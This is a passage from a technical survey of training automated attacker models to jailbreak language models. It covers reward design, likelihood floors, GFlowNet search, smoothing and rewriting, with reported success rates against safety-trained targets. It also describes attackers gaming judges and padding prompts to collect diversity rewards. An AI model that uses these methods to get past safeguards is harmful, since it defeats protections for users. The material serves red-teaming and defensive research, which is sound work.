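This reward was mainly meant to make the prompts more varied. Each goal comes with its own example, so an attacker that wrote the same prompt for every goal would score poorly on most of them. It worked to some extent. In tests on unsafe content, an attacker trained with this reward and a goal-specific judge had a diversity of 0.11 and a success rate of 89%, compared with 0.02 and 96% for one trained with plain reinforcement learning. Further tests that varied the parts of the reward suggested that resemblance contributed more to the diversity than the goal-specific judge did.

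Rewarding similarity to the examples probably keeps prompts readable, but only as a by-product of the examples being readable. The vectors represent meaning, not grammar, so a jumble of the example's key words might score nearly as well as a sentence. The reward can also keep the attacker's prompts too close to the example. When Beutel and colleagues trained attackers to hide instructions in web pages and other outside text, the version that made a single attempt per goal during training followed the example closely and changed little when asked for more attempts.

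They multiplied the parts of the reward together. An attack with a success score of 0.9 and a resemblance score of 0.1 has the same sum as one with 0.5 on both, but the products are 0.09 and 0.25. Multiplication therefore gives a lower reward to attacks that sacrifice one goal for another, and a designer could multiply in any of the fluency scores described here in the same way.

### Floors on likelihood

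A floor uses the reference model only to reject prompts. Above the floor, the attacker receives the judge's score unchanged. Below it, the attacker receives a penalty or nothing at all. The simplest version sets a minimum for the total log-likelihood,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \ge C,$$

for which Kwon and colleagues give −150 as an example. Unlike the KL penalty, it does not keep pushing the attacker towards the most predictable text. But every extra token lowers the total, so long prompts fail however natural they are. In their experiments, attackers trained with this floor wrote shorter prompts.

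They propose the Min-K floor, which looks only at the $k$ tokens that the reference model finds least likely. They borrowed the statistic from work on detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. If $K$ is the set of those tokens, the statistic and the reward are

$$M_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \in K} \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad R_{\mathrm{MinK}}(x) = \begin{cases} R(x) & \text{if } M_k(x) \ge \tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

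where $\tau$ is the floor.

Three invented prompts show the difference when $k = 3$. Prompt A is an ordinary sentence containing one rare name. Prompt B is equally short, but four of its ten tokens don't fit. Prompt C is a long, ordinary request.

| Prompt | Log-likelihoods of its tokens | Total | Floor of −40 on the total | Average of the three lowest | Min-K floor of −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
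| A | nine at −2, one at −9 | −27 | passes | −4.3 | passes |
| B | six at −1, four at −6 | −30 | passes | −6 | fails |
| C | thirty at −2 | −60 | fails | −2 | passes |

The floor on the total rejects the long, natural prompt and accepts the broken one, while Min-K classifies all three correctly. With $k = 1$, though, Min-K would reject A because of the name alone.

A limit on perplexity would also correct for length, and it could separate these prompts, whose perplexities are about 15, 20 and 7. But an attacker can lower a prompt's perplexity by padding it. If B gained twenty predictable tokens, each with a log-probability of −1, its perplexity would drop to about 5, below that of C. Its Min-K value would stay at −6 because the four misfitting tokens would remain.

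Min-K also has a loophole, because it allows a fixed amount of nonsense per prompt. Kwon and colleagues chose $k = 7$ and found the best balance of success and variety with a floor of around −10. Three nonsense tokens at −18 and four ordinary ones at −3 average about −9.4, so an otherwise fluent prompt with a three-token nonsense fragment would pass. Larger values of $k$ leave more room for such fragments. The number of unique attacks (distinct groups among the successful prompts) rose with $k$ and levelled off at about 6. Attackers trained with $k = 1$ or $k = 4$ wrote neither gibberish nor proper nouns.

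The height of the floor matters even more. With floors of −20 or lower, the attacker found no successful prompts. It is more likely that gibberish passed and the attacker settled on it than that too many attacks received penalties, as the paper claims. By the paper's own formula, a lower floor rejects fewer prompts, and the gibberish explanation also fits its comparison with training without any floor.

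A prompt just above the floor gets the same reward as a perfectly natural one, and there are many more odd ways to word a request than natural ones. We should therefore expect much of the attacker's output to lie close to the floor. The floor's level would then determine how natural the typical prompt is, as well as the worst one.

### How the terms compare

Kwon and colleagues tested four rewards, always with Qwen2.5-1.5B as the attacker and its instruction-tuned version as the target. They used two GFlowNet objectives. The older one requires an estimate of the sum of all rewards, while their own avoids this by comparing prompts in pairs. The table gives the number of unique attacks among 1,024 prompts.

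| Fluency term | Older objective | Newer objective |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Reference likelihood as a factor | 14 | 20 |
| Floor on total log-likelihood | 65 | 78 |
| Min-K floor | 67 | 108 |

The paper gives no error margins for these counts, but its other results suggest how much they might vary. The complete method, which adds a filter for noisy rewards to the newer objective and Min-K, found 107 unique attacks in one analysis, 121 in another and an average of 134 over three runs, with a standard deviation of about 13. The difference between 65 and 67 is therefore too small to be meaningful, while the one between 78 and 108 is suggestive. The increases from no fluency term to the reference factor, and from the reference factor to either floor, are too large to attribute to chance.

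So some fluency term was necessary in this setting, and a floor on likelihood worked better than a reward for it. But the number of unique attacks measures success and variety, not readability. A looser term may do well partly because it allows odd prompts that a stricter one would block, and the counts don't separate these from good prompts that the reference factor wrongly suppressed. The counts also come from GFlowNet training, and the four terms might rank differently for an attacker trained to maximise reward.

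### Novelty and entropy pull the other way

Designers usually add a fluency term alongside others that fight repetition, and these can work against it. An entropy bonus rewards the attacker for spreading its output widely. Adding one with weight $\lambda_H$ to the penalised objective changes the highest-scoring attacker to

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{\lambda/(\lambda + \lambda_H)}\; e^{r(x)/(\lambda + \lambda_H)}.$$

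The exponent on the reference likelihood is now less than 1, so differences in fluency matter less. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.001$ and $\lambda_H = 0.01$, which makes the exponent 1/11. A fluent prompt's lead of 57 nats over a garbled one shrinks to about 5.

That might still be enough if there were as many fluent prompts as garbled ones. But the earlier example used to derive the KL penalty's effect had about 5 × 10²¹ garbled strings for each fluent prompt. With that ratio and these weights, the optimal policy would produce mostly garbled text unless garbled text received about 0.49 less reward than fluent text. Unlike a KL penalty of this size, a gibberish classifier can lower the reward by that much.

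Training stops far short of this optimum, so the practical effect is milder. In the film-review task, the entropy bonus slightly raised both the diversity of meaning and the share of toxic responses, and left the diversity of wording unchanged. The share of toxic responses dropped considerably only when Hong and colleagues raised the bonus's weight to 1.

Novelty rewards can encourage an attacker to add arbitrary tokens to its prompts. Hong and colleagues kept every prompt the attacker had written during training and rewarded new ones for differing from them in wording and in meaning. Each reward had a weight of 1, a thousand times that of the KL penalty. If the attacker added five arbitrary tokens, each with a log-likelihood of −15, the KL penalty would lower its total reward by at most 0.075. If those tokens also reduced the wording overlap with earlier prompts by 0.1, the total reward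 would rise even though the attacker had not found a new attack.

Beutel and colleagues saw their attackers add arbitrary text to prompts, which was an easy way to earn the reward for diversity. They introduced a length penalty, which limits padding, but a short prompt can still contain nonsense.

How the reward measures novelty also matters. Zhao and colleagues observed that a reward based on the average distance to all earlier prompts leads the attacker to repeat outliers. Suppose the attacker has written 10,000 prompts and then finds one whose average similarity to them is 0.2. After 100 repetitions of that prompt, the average has risen only to about 0.21, so the novelty reward has barely fallen. Zhao and colleagues instead compared each prompt with its 16 nearest neighbours. After 16 repetitions, all 16 neighbours are copies, the similarity is 1 and the novelty reward is gone. This stops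 the attacker from exploiting one outlier, but strange text is also far from its nearest neighbours and still earns a novelty reward, so a fluency term is still needed.

A designer need not drop novelty rewards to protect fluency. When Casper and colleagues removed their novelty reward, the attacker's prompts degenerated into little more than two repeated words. When repetition makes prompts unreadable, rewarding diversity helps with both problems.

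### Does the KL penalty do more harm than good?

*PISmith* (2026) argues that the KL penalty ties the attacker to a model that has not learned any attacks. Hong and colleagues had already argued that if the reference model is bad at red-teaming, an attacker trained to imitate it will be too. They kept the penalty but added the entropy bonus partly to let the attacker move away from the reference model.

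As shown earlier, one part of the penalty rewards entropy and the other rewards likelihood under the reference model. The entropy part favours variety regardless of the reference model, so the objection applies only to the likelihood part. That part lowers the objective for every prompt that is unlikely under the reference model, whether the prompt is nonsense or a kind of attack the model would rarely generate.

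How much this matters depends on $\lambda$. Suppose the reference model would write a certain kind of fluent attack once in a million attempts, and the trained attacker writes it nearly every time. The log ratio is then about 13.8 nats. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the attacker loses 0.69 of reward, enough to make it give up an excellent attack. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it loses only 0.014, so the objection matters little. But the same weight also applies to garbled text, and at 0.001 the penalty does little to prevent it, as the loss of 0.057 in the earlier example showed.

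The counterargument is that the attacker needs something to keep its prompts close to ordinary language, even if it isn't the KL penalty. If a designer removes the penalty and keeps an entropy bonus, nothing in the objective favours fluent text. The experiment by Kwon and colleagues supports both sides. Without any fluency term, their attackers found nothing, but the reference factor, which acts much like a KL penalty, limited them to 14 and 20 unique attacks.

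One remedy is to use a reference model already trained on some attacks, as Perez and colleagues did with a model fine-tuned on successful questions. This may not be enough. Kwon and colleagues also fine-tuned their attacker on harmful requests before the main training, and if their reference model was a copy of that fine-tuned attacker, as is usual, the reference factor was still restrictive.

The more promising remedy is to replace the likelihood part with a limit, such as a Min-K floor or a cap on the gibberish probability. The Min-K floor still uses a reference model, but only to check that the wording is ordinary. An attack that the model is unlikely to generate can pass if each word follows plausibly from the words before. A designer can then reward entropy or novelty separately. The case for a limit in ordinary reinforcement learning remains mostly theoretical, because Zhao and colleagues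 kept a KL penalty alongside their limit and Kwon and colleagues tested their floors only with GFlowNets.

### Checking fluency independently

A good score on the fluency term used in training is weak evidence that the prompts are readable, because the attacker was trained to raise that score. Zhao and colleagues showed the same problem with harm scores. When they scored each attacker's prompts with a second classifier that was not used in training, the attacker trained only to maximise the harm score had a much lower success rate. Testers can check fluency the same way, by scoring the final prompts with a language model from a different family or a gibberish classifier trained on different data.

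A perplexity figure needs a baseline, such as human-written prompts for the same purpose, scored by the same model. If 5% of an attacker's prompts are garbled and the rest are very predictable, their average log-likelihood may be higher than that of the human prompts. The tester should therefore compare the worst 5% of each set. The tester should also calculate the Min-K statistic under the new model, because padding can lower the perplexity of a prompt that contains nonsense.

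People should then read a sample, because both kinds of model can accept text that no user would write. The sample should come from the successful prompts, since these will include any nonsense that the judge wrongly scores as a success. Taking a few prompts from each cluster keeps one large group of near-duplicates from crowding out the rest. Mixing in human-written prompts without labelling them shows how often readers call ordinary text unnatural.

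The sample can be small, but a smaller sample supports a weaker conclusion. If readers find nothing unnatural in 30 randomly drawn prompts, the true share of unnatural prompts could still plausibly be as high as 10%. With 100 prompts, that upper limit falls to about 3%.

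## Smoothing: retraining the attacker on the prompts it found

A fluency term acts while the attacker is still learning, so a badly chosen weight can spoil the whole run. Lee and colleagues made the final attacker depend less on that choice by adding a second stage of training, which they call smoothing. They first trained an attacker as a GFlowNet and stored the prompts it wrote along the way. They then discarded the trained attacker and retrained the original one to imitate the stored prompts that had worked and were reasonably likely as text.

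### Searching with a GFlowNet

The starting attacker was a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, which Lee and colleagues had already fine-tuned on 3,003 harmful requests from public datasets. That fine-tuned model is also the reference model. The reward multiplies a harm factor by a likelihood factor:

$$R(x) = \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\phi(y \mid x)}\big[\log p_\psi(c=1 \mid x, y)\big]\Big)\cdot p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}.$$

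The positive numbers $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are temperatures. Lowering $\beta$ exaggerates differences in harm, and lowering $\gamma$ exaggerates differences in likelihood. With their settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the harm score is raised to the tenth power, so a prompt that scores 0.9 has a harm factor about 360 times that of a prompt that scores 0.5.

The formula averages the logarithms of the judge's scores, so the reward favours prompts that work nearly every time. Suppose four responses to a prompt score 0.95 and the fifth is a refusal that scores 0.01. The ordinary average is 0.76, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.38.

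The attacker should write each prompt with probability $R(x)/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. Nobody can compute that sum, so the method learns an estimate of it, $Z_\theta$, together with the attacker's weights. Both learn from the trajectory balance loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x;\theta) = \big(\log Z_\theta + \log p_\theta(x) - \log R(x)\big)^2.$$

The loss is zero for every prompt only when the attacker's probabilities match the rewards. If the expression in brackets is negative, the attacker writes the prompt too rarely, and the update makes the prompt more likely. If it is positive, the update makes the prompt less likely, even if the prompt is an excellent attack. This limits repetition, because the loss grows when the attacker writes a prompt more often than its reward justifies.

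The loss compares a prompt's probability with its reward, regardless of who wrote the prompt or when, so training can reuse old prompts. Each item in a batch is equally likely to be new or to come from a replay buffer, which stores earlier prompts with their rewards. Reusing these prompts helps the attacker retain attacks it might otherwise forget, and requires no further queries to the target. For about half of the new prompts, the attacker's sampling temperature varies at random between 0.5 and 2. High temperatures make it more likely to produce wording it would otherwise rarely use.

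The search still takes a lot of compute. Training ran for 5,000 updates with 128 prompts each. If half of these prompts were new, the attacker wrote about 320,000. With five responses to each, the target had to generate about 1.6 million responses, and the judge had to score them.

### Why the search does not produce the final attacker

In principle, well-chosen temperatures would make the GFlowNet itself a good attacker. Lee and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of choosing them with the three grammatical, high-scoring prompts discussed earlier, whose log-likelihoods are about −83, −88 and −26. The most likely prompt, at −26, is a short, plain request for help disrupting a business. The other two are longer requests, one about financial fraud and one about drugs.

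The prompt at −88 has the highest harm score of the three. But with $\gamma = 1$, its likelihood is so much lower that a perfectly trained GFlowNet would generate the short request more than 10²⁶ times as often. In practice, it would never generate the longer prompt.

Changing the temperatures doesn't solve this. The longer prompt is ahead by only 0.03 in the harm part of the log reward and behind by 62 nats in likelihood. Closing that gap would require weighting harm about 2,000 times as heavily. At that weight, a judge that overrated a prompt by one percentage point would offset at least 20 nats of likelihood, and the attacker would start exploiting the judge's mistakes. The prompt at −83 scores slightly lower on harm than the short request, so no value of $\beta$ would help it. Raising $\gamma$ to 10 would shrink its deficit from 57 nats to about 6, but would also shrink the deficit of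 garbled text by the same factor.

### Filtering, resetting and imitating

Retraining starts by filtering the new prompts the attacker wrote during the search. The filter keeps a prompt if its harm score is at least 0.7 and its log-likelihood under the reference model is at least −100. The harm score here is again based on averaged logarithms, without the temperature. A single response that scores below 0.17 therefore excludes a prompt, even if the other four score 1.

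Both of the long prompts pass this filter, although the ideal GFlowNet would almost never sample them. The filter only checks whether a prompt's log-likelihood is above a threshold, so it treats −88 the same as −26.

However, the likelihood threshold is loose because it is a floor on total log-likelihood, which has the weakness described in the previous section. For example, a string of ten tokens with a log-likelihood of −9.5 each passes with a total of −95, although its perplexity is about 13,000. The filter removes long unnatural prompts but can let short ones through, so it depends on the search having produced few of them.

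Next, the attacker returns to its starting weights. During the search, it may have learned to write prompts that fooled the judge, or to overuse certain phrases. Retraining from the search weights would remove these habits only gradually, because training the attacker to imitate the surviving prompts makes other prompts less likely only as a side effect. After a reset, it can pick up such habits only from the surviving prompts. The starting weights come from the model fine-tuned on harmful requests, so the attacker doesn't have to relearn what those requests look like. Lee and colleagues did not test retraining without the reset, so the reset's contribution is unknown.

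The attacker then learns to imitate the survivors by maximum likelihood, the ordinary method of training a language model on a set of texts. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of survivors, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MLE}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \log p_\theta(x).$$

This formula includes neither the harm score nor the reference likelihood, so every surviving prompt counts equally. This smooths out the differences in their reward. For example, if two prompts score 0.95 and 0.90 and have the same reference likelihood, a perfect GFlowNet would generate the higher-scoring one about 220 times as often at $\beta = 0.01$ and about 1.7 times as often at $\beta = 0.1$. Retraining gives the two prompts equal weight at both values of $\beta$.

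The logarithm also raises the loss of an attacker that rarely writes some of the surviving prompts. If there are four, an attacker that writes one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time has a loss of 3.5, while one that writes all four equally often has a loss of 1.4.

But smoothing weights each prompt equally, not each kind of attack. If 8,000 of 9,000 surviving prompts are variations on one request, an attacker that imitates them faithfully will write a version of that request about 89% of the time. Smoothing preserves any imbalance in the attacks the search found, and it can't add attacks the search missed.

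### What the retraining changed

The GFlowNet wrote varied and successful prompts without retraining against GPT-2 and Dolly-v2-7b, which have no safety training. It did much worse against safety-trained targets, probably because successes were too rare to guide it. Averaged over five runs, 11.6% of its prompts succeeded against Gemma-2b-it, a small safety-trained model from Google, before retraining and 85.2% after. An attacker trained with REINFORCE, a basic reward-maximising algorithm, reached 98.5% on the same target, but its prompts were almost identical to one another.

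Filtering helps explain the increase. Even a perfectly trained GFlowNet generates many prompts that fail, because harmless prompts are numerous and often very likely as text. The filter removes them, so the attacker is retrained only on successful prompts.

The retraining is also cheap, because it needs neither the target nor the judge once the survivors have been chosen. Lee and colleagues give these costs for an attack on Llama-2-7b-chat:

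| Training | Time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 5 days 7 h 24 min | 77.7 GB |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 4 days 7 h 22 min | 79.9 GB |
| GFlowNet search | 1 day 17 h 37 min | 77.7 GB |
| Retraining on the survivors | 1 h 58 min | 37.3 GB |

The retraining takes up about 4.5% of the time for the two phases together.

Retraining also made the result less sensitive to the temperature $\beta$. Lee and colleagues repeated the search with values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1. Depending on the value, the GFlowNet alone lost much of its variety or much of its success rate, while the retrained attackers kept a good balance of both across the range. This is expected, because $\beta$ affects which prompts the search finds but not how much weight each retained prompt gets in retraining. The two thresholds now influence that balance instead. The paper doesn't vary them, but they are easier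 to adjust, since a tester can change a threshold and retrain in two hours without repeating the search.

To find out whether the search method mattered, Lee and colleagues replaced the GFlowNet with PPO and novelty rewards, the method of Hong and colleagues, and attacked Llama-2-7b-chat. The GFlowNet search yielded 9,021 usable prompts, about 3% of the new prompts it wrote. The attacker trained on them succeeded 62.7% of the time, with an average distance in meaning of 0.68. The PPO search yielded none, so there were no prompts to retrain the attacker on.

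The experiment shows that smoothing needs a search that finds successful prompts. It is weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that the search must be a GFlowNet, because the only alternative tested failed completely. A more informative comparison would have been to skip the search and filter 320,000 prompts from the starting attacker. Against Gemma-2b-it, that attacker succeeded 4% of the time according to one table in the paper and 15% in another. Even the lower rate would give more than 12,000 successes before the stricter filter. Perez and colleagues ran a similar experiment with supervised fine-tuning, which little more than doubled their attacker's success rate. This suggests that the GFlowNet search does contribute, but the two studies differ in their models, judges and filters.

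The attacker may also have memorised the survivors. The retraining ran for 1,000 updates with 2,048 prompts each, so the attacker saw each of the 9,021 survivors about 227 times. But the survivors had passed a strict test on five responses, so most of them should work again, and an attacker that only recited them should succeed much more often than the observed 62.7%. Many of its prompts, including many of the failures, were therefore probably new. Lee and colleagues don't report what share of the output repeats a stored prompt, but a tester could easily check by comparing the two sets.

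### Does smoothing restore fluency?

Smoothing should help keep the attacker's prompts fluent. Even if the search ends in gibberish, the stored prompts include those the attacker wrote before it degenerated. The reset undoes the damage to the attacker's weights, and the filter limits how unlikely the remaining prompts can be. Ordinary language-model training on readable prompts should then produce an attacker that writes readable prompts.

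Lee and colleagues report no measurement of how readable the smoothed attacker's prompts are. They give success rates and distances in meaning, but no perplexities, likelihoods or human ratings, and they don't compare the prompts' readability with that of the GFlowNet's prompts before retraining.

Smoothing could even make the typical prompt less natural. A perfect GFlowNet would almost never write a prompt at −83 if one at −26 worked equally well, but the filter accepts both and the retraining treats them alike. Smoothing therefore moves probability towards less likely text if the GFlowNet had learned its intended distribution, but towards more likely text if it had drifted into gibberish. Determining which happened requires likelihoods from both phases.

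The paper's appendix prints 35 prompts from smoothed attackers, seven for each of five targets. The 14 aimed at GPT-2 and Dolly-v2-7b, the targets without safety training, are well-formed sentences that a hostile user might type. The 21 aimed at safety-trained targets are all recognisable as English requests, but roughly half contain something a person would be unlikely to write, such as a verb or noun repeated for no reason, a missing word or a compound with no clear meaning. The researchers chose the examples, so that share is weak evidence about the output as a whole. But the examples show that broken phrases can remain after both the filter and the retraining.

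The contrast between the two groups of targets may arise because a safety-trained model refuses most plainly worded harmful requests, so a larger share of the successful prompts are odd or ambiguous. Some may succeed because the target interprets a confused request as harmless. Retraining on these prompts then teaches the attacker to write confused requests. A small model like GPT-2 may also make errors of its own. Lee and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and larger attacker, succeeded more often and wrote more varied prompts, but again they did not measure its fluency.

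Smoothing also doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. When Lee and colleagues used a hate-speech classifier as the judge against Llama-2-7b-chat, the smoothed attacker wrote prompts asking for violence against invented groups of people. The target refused, but the classifier gave the four exchanges printed in the paper harm scores between 0.72 and 0.96, perhaps because the refusals repeated words from the requests. Llama Guard scored the same exchanges at 0.02 or less. A filter that relies on the same judge used in the search will keep the prompts it misjudged, and retraining then teaches the attacker to write more like them.

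### Training without an estimate of Z

Later researchers have mostly tried to improve the search, starting with the estimate of $Z$. Suppose a prompt has a reward of 0.5, the true $Z$ is 100, and the attacker writes the prompt with probability 0.001. The target probability is 0.5/100 = 0.005, so with the correct $Z$ the loss pushes the probability up. If $Z$ is estimated at 1,000 instead, the target becomes 0.0005 and the loss pushes the probability down. For newly sampled prompts, such errors cancel on average, though they add noise in a small batch. For prompts from the replay buffer, they may not cancel.

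Kwon and colleagues removed $Z$ by comparing prompts in pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_1, x_2;\theta) = \Big(\log\frac{p_\theta(x_1)}{p_\theta(x_2)} - \log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\Big)^2.$$

If one prompt has a reward of 0.8 and another 0.2, the attacker should write the first prompt four times as often as the second. The loss compares this ratio with the attacker's actual ratio, so $Z$ cancels. The loss is provably zero for all pairs only when the attacker samples in proportion to reward, so the ideal attacker is the same as under trajectory balance. Comparing every pair in a batch adds almost no computation, because the models process each prompt only once.

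Pairs also combine the noise in two rewards. The target's responses vary, so small differences between rewards can be accidental. Kwon and colleagues therefore ignore any pair whose log rewards differ by less than a threshold, a step they call noisy gradient pruning. With their threshold of 0.5, the larger reward must be at least 1.65 times the smaller. Training ignores a pair with rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 but uses one with 0.8 and 0.3. Pruning doesn't change the ideal attacker as long as a chain of usable pairs connects all the prompts. For example, the prompts at 0.8 and 0.6 can each be compared with one at 0.1, which fixes the ratio between the first two.

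The table shows how each change affected an attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. All versions used the Min-K floor from the previous section. The batch-mean and batch-median versions replace $\log Z_\theta$ with the mean or median of $\log R(x) - \log p_\theta(x)$ over the current batch.

| Training objective | Unique attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance with a learned $Z$ | 67 | 85.8% |
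| Batch mean in place of $Z$ | 106 | 91.4% |
| Batch median in place of $Z$ | 110 | 86.7% |
| Pairwise comparison | 108 | 82.9% |
| Pairwise comparison with pruning | 121 | 92.2% |

With each of the three replacements, the method found about 40 more unique attacks than with the learned $Z$. So the benefit comes from dropping the learned estimate, and the pairwise form is only one way to do that, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge. They say its particular advantage is that it makes the pruning possible. But the evidence for the pruning is weak, because the pruned version found only 13 more unique attacks than the unpruned one, which is about the standard deviation between runs of their complete method.

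Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, reached the same diagnosis with larger models. They studied FlowRL, an earlier method that uses a small neural network to predict a separate $Z$ for each request. The network starts from random weights and gets only a few hundred updates. When they replaced its predictions with random numbers, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 36.2%, against 35.6% with the trained network. The network had learned nothing useful, and it also made training unstable. In one run, the gradients exceeded a million in size at 55 of 421 updates, whereas with the paper's new method they never exceeded about 6.

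Their replacement is an average over the group of $G$ outputs that the model has just written for the same request $q$:

$$\log \hat{Z}(q) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big[w\,r(x_i) + \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_i \mid q) - \log p_\theta(x_i \mid q)\big],$$

where $w$ is the weight of the reward. This is close to the batch mean in the table above. They also clip extreme errors and correct for the gap between the model that wrote the outputs and the one being updated.

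For red-teaming, Liu and colleagues trained an attacker that holds a conversation over several turns. Averaged over three targets, its first attempt succeeded on 82.5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 79.5% of those in HarmBench, two public test sets. This is a modest improvement over SEMA, the best earlier attacker of this kind in their comparison, which reached 80.1% and 75.0%. FlowRL did not converge on this task. Liu and colleagues also report a large gain in diversity, but they measured it on solutions to math problems, not on attacks.

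The method's training objective may do little to keep attacks readable. The loss divides the log ratio between the attacker and the reference model by the length of the text, to stop long outputs from dominating. For outputs of equal length $T$, the loss is zero when $p_\theta$ is proportional to $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{T w r(x)}$, which is the optimum under a KL penalty of weight $1/(Tw)$. With the default $w$ of 8 and attacks of 50 tokens, that weight is 0.0025. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an extra 0.15 of reward would offset a 60-nat drop in log-likelihood under the reference model, and the penalty would be even weaker for longer attacks. A few hundred updates will not reach this optimum, so the attacks may well be readable in practice, but the paper's red-teaming results include no measure of fluency.

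### Do better searches make smoothing unnecessary?

Results from Kwon and Liu and their colleagues suggest that some attackers may not need smoothing. Lee and colleagues introduced it largely because the GFlowNet was hard to tune and rarely succeeded against safety-trained targets. Kwon and colleagues describe no retraining on stored prompts, yet over 92% of their attacker's prompts succeeded, and these formed 134 unique attacks on average. An attacker that already succeeds this often has much less to gain from filtering out failures.

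But the comparison with the older method may not be a fair test of smoothing, because the GFlowNet baseline in that study may have skipped the retraining. Kwon and colleagues describe the baseline as Lee and colleagues' published code with trajectory balance and a replay buffer, and they don't mention retraining. Its output also looks unsmoothed, since the 1,024 prompts in each run used only about 78 different words and just 2% of their three-word sequences were distinct. If the baseline did omit the retraining, the difference between the roughly 18 unique attacks it found and 134 overstates the advantage over the full two-phase method.

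*Active Attacks* states that its GFlowNet baseline included the retraining, and the result shows the limits of smoothing, since imitating the prompts the search had found could not broaden the search. The baseline's prompts were fairly diverse by distance in meaning, but they clustered in few categories of harm. The prompts printed for one target are all questions about how to find out where somebody lives.

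The paper's remedy is to fine-tune the target at regular intervals during the search to refuse the attacks found so far, so that these no longer earn a reward. The researchers then reset the attacker, empty its replay buffer and let it search again. Variety levelled off after five rounds. Fine-tuning the target added only 1 hour 18 minutes to a search of 22 hours 34 minutes. After this change, the printed prompts for the same target covered six of the judge's 11 categories. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the target on each method's prompts. The copy trained on the baseline's prompts still gave harmful responses to 31% of the new method's prompts, while the copy trained on the new method's prompts did so for 0.07% of the baseline's.

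This better search still ends with smoothing, but here retraining an attacker on the prompts from all the rounds also combines their attacks in a single model. The attacker starts afresh in every round, so the last attacker has learned only the attacks that worked on a heavily defended target, and the earlier ones exist only as stored prompts.

No study has yet compared a stable modern search with and without the retraining. Until one does, smoothing is worth trying because a team can retrain a copy of the starting attacker in a couple of hours and compare it with the attacker from the search.

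The filter is also a good place for the independent checks suggested in the previous section, because it can remove wrongly rewarded prompts before the attacker learns to imitate them. A tester could require a second judge to agree that the response is harmful, replace the floor of −100 with a Min-K floor computed with an unrelated language model, and keep only a few prompts from each cluster. None of the studies here tested such a filter, and it might leave too few prompts to train on.

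## Rewriting unnatural prompts in plain language

In supervised rewriting, a second model, trained or instructed to paraphrase, tries to restate an effective attack in plain language. This could save attacks that smoothing would reject, because smoothing's likelihood filter can only keep or discard a prompt as the attacker wrote it, including any broken phrases. But unlike prompts that pass the filter, which have already worked on the target, a rewritten prompt still has to be tested.

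Rewriting also leaves the attacker unchanged, so the attacker will keep producing prompts that need rewriting. Supervised learning can reduce that need by teaching the attacker to write readable prompts, either before reinforcement learning or alternating with a search for attacks.

### Teaching the form of an attack first

Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) repeated Lee and colleagues' method with newer models in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*. The attacker was Qwen3-1.7b, the target was Gemma3-4b and the judge was Qwen3Guard-8b. Before the GFlowNet search, they fine-tuned the attacker on example attacks. These were the 2,500 prompts left in Lee and colleagues' dataset after they removed near-duplicates, plus 600 prompts of their own that used some form of manipulation.

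Fine-tuning gave the attacker the form of an attack but little success. The search and the retraining that followed supplied most of the rest:

| Training | Success rate | Average harm score | Similarity between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 8% | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning, GFlowNet search and retraining | 79% | 0.71 | 0.54 |

A success rate of 8% may still be essential, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. *Climbing the Hill* (2026), which deals with attacks hidden in outside text, explains the problem for algorithms that compare a group of prompts written for the same task. If all of them fail, their rewards are identical and the attacker learns nothing. With a pass-or-fail reward, a success probability of $s$ and a group of $K$ independent prompts, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

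$$1 - (1-s)^K - s^K.$$

For groups of 16, this is 1.6% when one prompt in a thousand succeeds and 74% when 8% succeed.

Some attackers also need fine-tuning because they refuse to write attacks. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) fine-tuned an attacker on 397 example conversations before reinforcement learning, and reports that the attacker frequently refused without this step.

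Researchers disagree about what the examples should teach. *PsychJail* (2026) trains an attacker that chooses among named persuasion techniques over several turns. It keeps only example conversations that have the right format and name a listed technique, whether or not the attack worked. The aim is to leave the attacker without a preference, so that reinforcement learning can discover which techniques work on a given target. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) instead aims to give the attacker knowledge of existing attacks from the start. It takes prompts from an earlier collection, removes those whose intent no longer matches the original request, and picks 2,000 varied ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then imitates them for new requests, and the same model is fine-tuned.

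That imitation step is a form of rewriting. The attacker learns from text in its own style, so fine-tuning on that text should disturb its ordinary language less than fine-tuning on the original prompts would. Examples of known attacks probably speed up early training against a well-defended target, but they also make it more likely that training will reinforce those attacks and never find others.

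Fine-tuning should also help readability, because the fine-tuned model usually becomes the reference model. A KL penalty or a likelihood floor then favors prompts that resemble the plainly worded fine-tuning examples. Ozcam and colleagues did not measure fluency, though the ten prompts they print are short, plain requests. They also ran no version without fine-tuning, so the contribution of fine-tuning to the 79% is unknown. The closest evidence is that changing only the fine-tuning data, from Lee and colleagues' original set to the expanded one, improved the final results.

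In a small test of transfer, Ozcam and colleagues trained one attacker in English and another in Turkish, then tried both on the larger Gemma3-12b. The English attacks kept their high success rate, while the Turkish ones lost much of theirs. The researchers suggest that the Turkish prompts were too similar to one another. The larger model may also be better at resisting harmful requests in Turkish, but a test on one model from the same family isn't enough to tell whether that is the cause.

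### Alternating between search and imitation

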